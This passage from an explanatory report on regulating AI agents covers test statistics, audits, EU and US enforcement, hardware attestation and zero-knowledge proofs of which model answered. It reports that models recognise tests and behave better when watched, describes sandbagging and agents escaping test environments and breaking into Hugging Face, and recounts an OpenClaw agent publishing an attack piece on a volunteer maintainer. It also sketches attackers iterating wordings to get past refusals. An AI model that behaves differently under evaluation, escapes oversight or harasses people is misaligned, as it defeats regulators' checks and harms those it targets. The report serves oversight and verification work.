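One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The approximation is poor when n is very small. After one successful shutdown drill, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so the drill provides almost no evidence of reliability. It is useful for exposing faults, such as the forgotten morning schedule.

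The same rule applies to logs. If the regulator picks 300 of the 12,000 orders in the suppliers' records at random and finds them all in the log, up to about 1% of the orders, or 120, could still be missing from the log.

Random sampling is much better at finding a common fault than at finding a few deliberate deletions. If someone deleted ten embarrassing orders out of the 12,000, a sample of 300 would have only a 22% chance of including any of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the regulator would have to check about 3,100 orders. Software can match order numbers, so the regulator should use it to compare all 12,000 and reserve sampling for work that people have to do, such as reading why the agent placed an order.

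### Attackers and repeated tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests that the agent will receive in use. A regulator can accidentally break the independence assumption by writing 20 forbidden requests and making 50 small variations of each. This produces 1,000 tests, but an agent that refuses one variation of a request will probably refuse the other 49. In the worst case, the regulator has only 20 independent tests, and the bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

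Attackers deliberately break the assumption that real requests will resemble the tested ones. Suppose only one wording in 100,000 gets the purchasing agent to order morphine. A regulator that tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker may find it in far fewer attempts than random testing would need, because he changes his wording after each reply and keeps whatever brings him closer. He can then use it on every hospital with the same agent, so the failure rate against him may be close to 100%, even though the regulator's estimate for ordinary requests was correct.

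Regulators should also hire skilled people to attack the agent and report how much effort they spent. For a hospital worried about attackers, a result such as "five experts found no way through in 200 hours" is more useful than a failure rate. The experts should have any inside information that a real attacker could obtain, and they should repeat their attacks after each major update.

### When the tested system differs from the one in service

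A provider may, deliberately or not, give the regulator a different version of an agent from the one its customers use. A test result may also be wrong a month later if the provider has since changed the system. Brundage and colleagues list small changes that can alter a system's risks, such as a new tool, a looser filter, a different safety classifier, or a rule that sends some users to another model at certain times of day.

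Testing through ordinary accounts largely avoids the problem, because the regulator gets the same version as customers. When the regulator needs special access, it can compare the version it is given with the public one by asking both the same questions many times, using questions that have no single right answer. If the tested version picks the cheaper of two similar gloves in 70% of 200 runs and the public version does so in 50%, the versions almost certainly differ. Matching results are weaker evidence that the versions are the same, since two systems can make the same choices about gloves and still have different limits on payments. Cryptography and special hardware could give stronger proof of which software is running.

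Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire. A certificate would list the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and it would lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changed materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. For the hospital's agent, a new tool that can spend money should count, unlike a new colour scheme. A small model update is harder to judge, so the regulator could have the provider repeat a short set of tests after each one.

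### When the model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company with no history or a crime that is suspiciously easy to commit. GPT-6 Astra detected such clues in AISI's simulations.

Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 800 of 1,000 tests as tests and refuses every forbidden order in those. In the other 200 it behaves as it would in service and completes 1% of the forbidden orders. The regulator sees two failures and reports a failure rate of 0.2%, but the rate in service is five times higher. If the regulator had seen no failures, only the 200 unrecognised tests would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

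A regulator doesn't know which tests a model recognised as tests. It can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a minimum count, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. This may reveal more than the written reasoning, but it is not yet a routine check with a known error rate.

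The most practical remedy is to make the tests more realistic. The regulator can copy a real order from the hospital's log, change one detail to make it forbidden, and send it during an ordinary working day. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. If the agent tries to exceed its permissions once in 10,000 test tasks but once in 500 real ones, the tests do not reflect how it behaves in service.

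Evaluation awareness matters most for refusals and the model's other choices, and much less for limits that ordinary software enforces, provided the agent cannot bypass the software. This is another reason for regulators to prefer permission limits where these are available.

### What each kind of access can establish

An inspector can do a good deal from outside, but some questions require the company's cooperation.

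| Access | What an inspector can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the agent treats ordinary customers | Why it behaves that way, and which systems the company uses only internally |
| Logs | What the agent did over months, and how often people overruled it | Actions that bypassed the log |
| Internal documents | What the company knew, promised and decided | Whether staff follow the documents |
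| Model internals | Whether the model may have abilities that it does not show in tests | How the scaffold, permissions and staff limit the model |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | What the staff do not know or will not disclose |

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They can switch its safety classifiers on and off, but they take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they spend months reading internal documents and log samples, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden system or a skilled fraud.

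The third level would give auditors access to everything for several years, and the fourth would be strict enough to catch deliberate deception by a company with ample resources. Neither was feasible in January 2026, according to the paper. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, at least about $1 million at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third or fourth. It recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

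The levels show that "independently audited" can mean very different things, but the paper lists regular unannounced inspections only at the fourth level. Regulators should not wait until then to run a shutdown drill, which needs a website, a clock and the authority to order a stop. The paper also leaves out companies that only use other companies' models. Even an excellent audit of a model provider would not show whether a hospital using the provider's model had set a spending limit.

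### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models before its powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to a cybersecurity model, but that the Commission did not yet have access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company.

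Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. A company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and every kind of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. This partly makes up for the slowness of Article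 93.

The Commission can also have the provider switch off any logging of the evaluation. In refusal tests, this prevents the provider from studying the questions and training its model to pass. In a test of the provider's monitor, though, logging should stay on because it may be part of what the Commission wants to test.

The Commission has so far relied on written questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the first requests on 26 August, three days before the date Mondaq gives. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data and copyright.

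The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the questions to 6 November, while Bloomberg dates them to October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report can't solve that problem, because companies can't report what they haven't noticed, but comparing their logs with other parties' records might.

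On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the AI Act does not cover their internal tests, because it exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

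The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But Article 92 covers models, not what customers build around them. The Commission could test whether the model behind the purchasing agent refuses to buy morphine, but not whether the hospital's payment software would stop the order. The Act may not clearly require any authority to test that software, because the agent is probably not high-risk. The hospital would have to arrange its own tests through its contracts.

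### Audits, accords and pledges in the United States

Most inspection of AI companies in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but is not legally enforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

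An embedded evaluator could have challenged OpenAI's 27 June decision the day it was made, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers arrived weeks after the attack. But a company that invites evaluators can usually limit what they see and publish, as OpenAI did with those researchers. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), Hungary has proposed a stronger version that would put EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Officials with a legal right to be there would not need an invitation.

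State law is moving towards compulsory audits, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can make it easier to find an auditor and to remove a bad one. Its value depends on its entry requirements, as the TRUSTe privacy seals showed.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The deadline prevents the agency from blocking models indefinitely, but models would go untested if it had too few staff to evaluate them in time. The reviews would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass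 destruction, so they would not show whether a company can stop its agents.

### Who pays the auditor, and who does the work

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also recommend that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at the third level and above. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit from more audits. Their proposals on independence are more credible because they would restrict those same organisations.

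When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or management, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert. This is probably sensible, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked with the providers. But the Commission should publish the ties so that others can judge them.

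Staffing may be a bigger constraint than the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide, and that occasional inspections are poorly suited to agents. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

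The simpler tests do not need many people. One person spending five minutes on each result could read the results of 1,000 refusal tests in about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks. By contrast, a second-level audit of each of the 24 providers that signed the Code of Practice would cost at least $24 million by the paper's estimate. A regulator with a small budget should test many companies from outside and save the deep audits for those that fail or could do the most damage.

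### Safety cases

A regulator also needs a way to decide which tests matter, and a safety case can provide one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company writes it, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Safety cases are an established method in safety-critical engineering, and Brundage and colleagues propose research towards one that covers a whole AI company.

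For the hospital, the main claim might be that a faulty agent cannot spend more than €5,000 a day with one supplier without approval. The argument would rest on three smaller claims:

- **The payment software enforces the limit.** The evidence is a set of test orders just above and below it.
- **The agent has no other way to pay.** The evidence is an inventory of its credentials and a comparison of its log with the bank's records.
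- **The agent cannot change the limit.** The evidence is a list of the accounts that can edit the payment software, and a failed attempt to do so with the agent's own credentials.

The second claim is probably the weakest, because an agent may find a password that nobody listed, so the regulator should start there.

A safety case can look complete but leave out the most important risk. The hospital's case covers overspending but not the theft of patients' data. The company also decides what counts as safe and when it has tested enough. Martino Lena argues that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. This would help a regulator see that one company stopped after 100 clean tests and another after 10,000. The regulator should also be able to reject a choice, because 100 clean tests are too few for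 an agent that will handle a million orders.

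## Proof by cryptography and hardware

After a regulator tests the hospital's purchasing agent, the agent provider could switch to a cheaper model, or an administrator could turn off the monitor. The regulator might have only the company's word that neither had happened. Two technologies can provide better evidence. In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded. In a proof of inference, the provider uses cryptography to show that a particular model produced a particular reply. A regulator could check either one without relying on the provider's word or seeing secrets such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

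### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change. Phones already use such areas to guard cryptographic keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. If the agent provider ran the purchasing agent in this kind of environment, a regulator could check it in six steps.

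1. **Approving the software.** An auditor reviews the agent's code and settings, computes a hash of them and adds this value to an approved list.
2. **Measuring.** When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads into the protected area. The result is the measurement.
3. **Asking for a report.** The regulator sends the machine a new random number.
4. **Signing.** The processor signs a report with a key that the chip maker has certified. The report contains the measurement, the random number and a public key that the agent's software has just created.
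5. **Checking.** The regulator checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement is on the approved list, and that the random number is the one it sent. An old report would fail the last check.
6. **Connecting.** The regulator encrypts its messages with the public key in the report. Only the measured software has the matching private key, so the provider cannot show a report from one machine and answer from another.

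*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the machine "was launched with the approved software state". The measurement is taken at launch, so it may still match if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later and changes what the program does.

### Attesting the purchasing agent

The regulator would want to check at least three of the purchasing agent's programs.

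| Program | What the measurement should cover | What a match shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the software that runs them | The machine loaded the audited model | Hidden text on a web page tricks the model |
| Monitor | The code and the rules, including spending limits | The machine loaded the audited rules | An order takes a route that avoids the monitor |
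| Logging software | The code and the address to which it sends hashes | The audited program writes the log | A tool gives the program false information |

The measurement has to include the settings. If the hospital keeps its €5,000 daily limit in a separate file that the processor does not measure, someone could raise the limit to €50,000 and the check would still succeed.

Attestation could also fix a weakness in tamper-evident logs. Zhang accepts that his logging program cannot protect its records from someone with full control of the machine. He proposes running the program in protected hardware and keeping copies of the log's Merkle root elsewhere, but he has not built this defence.

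A valid report about one copy of the agent does not rule out a second copy with no monitor. The hospital's identity provider could deal with this by issuing payment tokens only to software that passes attestation. An unmonitored copy could still run, but it would have no token to pay with.

The hospital may need reports from several companies, because its scaffold, model and sub-agents can run on different machines. Some of those reports are not available. Google and Amazon both sell protected computing, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, found that their main services for renting models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, did not offer customers attested replies. A hospital that gets its model through either service could attest its own monitor and log but not the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using similar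 technology to protect model weights and users' data.

### What a regulator still has to trust

Attestation reduces the need to trust the provider, but the regulator must still trust the chip maker, the firmware (the low-level software in the chip) and whoever approved the measurement. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation ties a service to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Researchers have defeated protected hardware by exploiting firmware bugs, physically tampering with machines, and inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. Physical tampering is a particular concern because the company under inspection may own the machine.

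A match between the measurement and the approved value shows only that the software is the version the auditor reviewed, including any bugs the auditor missed. If the agent provider releases an update every week, someone has to review 52 versions a year. But the regulator would not need the provider to announce a change, because the new measurement would no longer match. This would make it much easier to enforce the expiring audit certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose.

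Protection slows computing modestly. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 chip in which it reduced the amount of text processed by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one. Readiness is the larger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100 the most relevant chip for regulators because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, but rates attestation on AI chips as needing research and development before regulators can rely on it.

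### Weight commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider that does not want to depend on a chip maker can start by publishing a commitment to its model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. The provider cannot change the data afterwards without detection, but it can reveal selected parts and prove that they match the commitment. One example is the root of a Merkle tree, which the hospital can use for its log.

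A commitment alone does not show which model answered the hospital's request, or that the committed model is any good. An auditor with access to the weights has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that passed the audit. The provider then needs to connect each reply to it, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof of inference. "Inference" means running the model, and "zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about the secret data beyond the truth of the claim. The claim has two parts:

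C = Commit(W) and y = F(W, x)

Here W is the weights, C the published commitment, x the prompt, y the reply and F the procedure for running the model. The regulator sees C, x, y and the proof, but never W.

To produce the proof, the provider writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate results. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the provider answers with a short formula, which roughly halves the remaining problem. Because the numbers are random, a provider with a false sum is extremely unlikely to pass every round. For steps that are not sums, the provider shows that each input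 and its output appear together in an agreed table.

For the hospital, such a proof could show that the committed model wrote a glove order after receiving the text of a supplier's page, but not that the page's claims were true or that the monitor checked the order. Song states that his system does not prove that the results from outside tools are true.

### The cost of proving a reply

Proofs have become much faster to produce. Xia and colleagues report that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens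 a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to the Anthropic report summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves longer texts on a smaller model. The figures below are all the developers' own and come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

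| System | Parameters in the model | Proving speed | Time compared with running the model | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | — | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion in use | About 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | About 19 MB | Yes |
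| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | About 570 seconds for one reply | About 103 times | About 8 MB | By design, but the mathematical proof is unfinished |

Checking a proof is much easier than producing one. A regulator can check a FlashProve proof in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, without the weights or a graphics chip. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

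These systems are still far from handling the most advanced models in service. FlashProve's comparison with a standard serving program implies that proofs would need about 72 graphics chips for every chip that processes prompts. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which may not be enough for one supplier's page and the agent's instructions. Sable has reached 16,384 tokens, and at that length about half the work is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, so an agent that runs for hours would take far more computation to cover. Leading companies generally don't publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders cannot calculate precisely how much computation proofs for those models would take.

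FlashProve and Sable also generate proofs for an exact whole-number version of a model, whereas companies normally run versions that use approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model matches the original's next token 86.3% of the time and is somewhat worse at predicting text.

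FlashProve's makers describe it as a research prototype, and Anthropic has not announced that it will use it in its commercial services. By default, each proof checks only one generated token. Solberg also points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short, because the shortened version is still valid. That could matter if the missing part warned the purchasing manager.

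### Proving only a sample

A regulator could require full proofs for a random sample of replies instead of every reply. The provider would commit to each reply as it produces it, and the regulator would then pick the sample. If 10% of the replies came from the wrong model, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. The provider must commit before the regulator picks, because otherwise it could prepare honest answers for just the replies in the sample.

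Proving only a sample of requests makes the costs manageable. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices. If the purchasing agent made 2,000 such requests a day, proving them all would cost $128 a day, and proving a random 1% would cost $1.28. Song also proposes proving about 1% of replies, but even that would roughly double the computing needed to run the model.

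Other systems save work by checking only parts of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a sampled proof for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only from a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation and almost no time to reveal one sampled part, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The sampling method gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it leaves most of the computation unchecked.

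A sampled proof should come with a statement of how much cheating it tolerates. Under the default settings of Song's system, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. For a glove order, even 10% may be too high, because changing one token can change the quantity ordered.

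### Detecting a swapped model from its replies

A regulator can also check for a swapped model without the provider's help. It sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same model. How useful the test is depends on its false-alarm rate (the share of honest providers it wrongly flags) and its power (the share of dishonest providers it detects).

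Early tests for whether a provider had substituted another model were easy to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined one that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. When a provider sent a random 20% of requests to another model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, so it was no more likely to flag that provider than an honest one. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results.

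*API-TAIL* (2026) handles both problems better. It first adjusts for harmless differences in how randomly each service picks its words. It then counts the replies that the trusted model would have been very unlikely to produce, and compares that count with the counts from a range of honest set-ups. In tests on services for two model families, it kept false alarms within its limit for all 26 honest services. It detected substitution when 10% of replies were swapped, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents. A provider that swaps fewer replies may still escape detection. The regulator also needs a trusted copy of the model, which it would have to get from the provider if the model is closed.

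A provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The regulator should treat a positive result as a reason to inspect, not as proof of fraud, because testing 24 honest providers every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms a year.

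A regulator with the model's weights can do better by running the same request itself and comparing the results. *DiFR* (2025) takes this approach and allows for small differences between machines. According to Song, it separates a normal model from a heavily compressed one almost perfectly. Song dismisses such methods for customers of closed models, who never get the weights. But the European Commission can demand the weights, so the method could suit its evaluations well.

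### Audits inside protected hardware

Companies often do not want to give auditors their model weights, and auditors often do not want companies to see their test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes keeping both secret by running the test inside protected hardware. The two sides load the model, the test program and the questions, and the machine runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Users could later check that they are dealing with the model that passed. A prototype ran typical tests on Llama 3.1.

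Cryptography could replace the hardware for some tests. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company can prove that a model it has cryptographically committed to reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. For 512-token inputs, proving the operations the method covers took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

Both methods suit tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. A purchasing agent is harder to audit this way, because the protected machine would also have to contain the agent's tools and simulated suppliers. The company would need to inspect the test program, since a malicious one could leak the model's weights through its results.

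### How the methods compare

| Method | Claim it supports | Whom or what the regulator must trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | This machine loaded the approved software | The chip maker, the firmware and whoever approved the software | About 3% to 15% less output on an H100 | On sale for ordinary software; not yet ready for regulators on AI chips |
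| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this reply | The cryptography, the checking program and whoever matched the commitment to the audited model | About 70 to 100 times the time needed to run the model | Research prototypes |
| Sampled proof | At least a stated share of the computation was correct | The same, plus a fair choice of samples | From milliseconds to many minutes | Research prototypes |
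| Comparison of replies | The replies look like the trusted model's | The trusted copy and the statistics | Cents and a few minutes of computing | Usable now if the regulator has a copy |
| Audit in protected hardware | This model got this score on this test | The same as for attestation, plus the test's designer | The test itself, plus the cost of protection | Prototype |

Anthropic expects regulators to be among the users of these proofs. It suggests that the proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on the speed of AI development (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities*, 2026). FlashProve would cover only part of that, because it can show that an approved model wrote a reply but not that the company has no other model in training.

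### Whether proof of identity is worth the effort

A sceptic could reasonably object that the hard questions are about how agents behave, and that signatures can't answer them. The July attack supports this objection. Even if OpenAI had proved exactly which models its agents ran on, the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. Attesting its monitor would not have changed the decision of 27 June either, when the monitor worked and staff let the run continue.

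A behavioural test is informative only if the tested system is the one in service. Suppose a regulator sends a model 3,000 forbidden requests and it refuses them all. Its failure rate is then plausibly at most 0.1%. If the provider later sends a third of its customers' requests to a cheaper model that fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least about 1.7%. The regulator's result is still correct for the model it tested, but it badly understates the risk to customers. Proof of which model handled each request would show the regulator that the provider had switched models.

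This reply is right but answers only part of the objection. The same model can behave differently when it detects a test, or when it has different instructions and tools. A regulator can also get much of the benefit of proof of identity by testing through ordinary accounts. The proof adds most where those accounts cannot help, such as between tests and for models that a company uses only internally.

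The objection is much weaker for ordinary software than for models. An auditor can read the payment software's code and use a few tests to confirm that it rejects orders above the limit. If attestation then shows that the hospital is running that code with those settings, the regulator has good evidence of how the software will behave, as long as nobody has tampered with it since it started. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Regulators should start by asking for attestation of payment, monitoring and logging software, for which protected hardware is already on sale, and use outside tests for the model until proofs require less computation.

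## Agents that no provider controls

Many of the controls described so far depend on a company that runs the model and can see its inputs and outputs. An agent built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have no such company. If the hospital copies one of these models onto its own server and connects it to a free scaffold, the model's developer doesn't know that the purchasing agent exists, so it can't identify the agent, log or monitor its actions, or end its inference.

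The hospital may have good reasons for this arrangement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that users of open-weight models can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for computing. No provider can change or withdraw the model, so the suspension of Fable 5 in June would not have affected this hospital. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) adds that many organisations want to depend less on a few proprietary or foreign providers, and that Canada's 2026 national AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative. Regulators therefore have to deal with both honest organisations that run their own agents and people who want to avoid oversight.

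### What remains of each control

The hospital can still identify its agent by signing the agent's requests with its own key. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) proposes free software for this and suggests Let's Encrypt as a model for certifying the identifiers. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit whose free website certificates helped spread encrypted connections. But an owner who wants to hide can leave the requests unsigned.

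The hospital can also keep its own logs. Zhang observes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act implicitly assumes a central provider controls the log, but someone who runs an agent at home is provider, deployer and overseer at once. He argues that people have a "right to history", meaning a right to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware.

However, Zhang's program cannot protect the record from someone with full control of the machine, in this case its owner. This is acceptable if she wants the log for her own use, but a regulator investigating her would need a Merkle root she had deposited elsewhere, or the records of the suppliers and the bank.

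Real-time monitoring and permission limits still work if the owner wants them, because they are ordinary software outside the model. Refusals are less dependable because whoever runs the model can train them away. Safeguards barely impeded AISI when it tested recent open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to hijack than American ones. The hospital should therefore rely even more on its payment software to stop a bad order.

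The hospital can shut down its own agent in the usual way. If an owner refuses to stop an agent, the company that rents out the machine it runs on can switch off the machine, and service operators can close the agent's accounts. The model's developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would not affect those copies.

### The OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer

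An agent can also fall outside a provider's control without using an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a user might combine systems from several companies, none of which would look significant enough to oversee. Something similar happened in February 2026 with MJ Rathbun, an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold people can install on their own machines.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that coding agents were sending the project many poor contributions, so it required a person who understood the changes to be involved in any new code. When an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, Shambaugh closed the request. The blog DeepakNess reports that about 30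 minutes later the agent replied with a link to an article it had published accusing him of gatekeeping.

MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise as an agent. Shambaugh had read this on its website, and Willison (2026) pointed to the crab and shrimp emoji in its profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. Finding its owner was much harder. Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to come forward and prove ownership by posting a unique code from one of the agent's accounts.

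The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), the operator ran the agent on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

| Party | Could it identify the owner? | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
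| Operator | Yes | Yes |
| Model providers | Perhaps, from customer accounts | Each could cut off its own model, but the operator could switch to another |
| Company renting out the server | Probably, from billing details | Yes, until the operator rented another server |
| GitHub | Perhaps, from the account's registration | It could close the account and remove the article, since it hosted both |
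| Shambaugh | No | No, he could only reject its code |

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator eventually stopped the agent by deleting the virtual machine and the server. The agent had by then run for six days after publishing the article. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, which would have been lost if GitHub had closed the account.

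Nobody has established whether the agent acted alone. According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have commissioned the article or read it before publication. Shambaugh found that the agent published it eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which suggests automation. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are the estimates of one person, who was the article's target, but he gives evidence for each possibility. Outsiders have no logs of what the agent did outside GitHub.

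The agent could edit the text file that contained its instructions. In that file, it was instructed not to back down, but also not to "be an asshole". If the operator's account is true, a scaffold rule requiring approval before the agent published anything would have given the operator a chance to stop the article.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones, so new abilities usually appear first in models that a provider can control. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index of general ability, the gap is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

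AISI measured the gap in hacking ability by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate, based on GLM-5.3.

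| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

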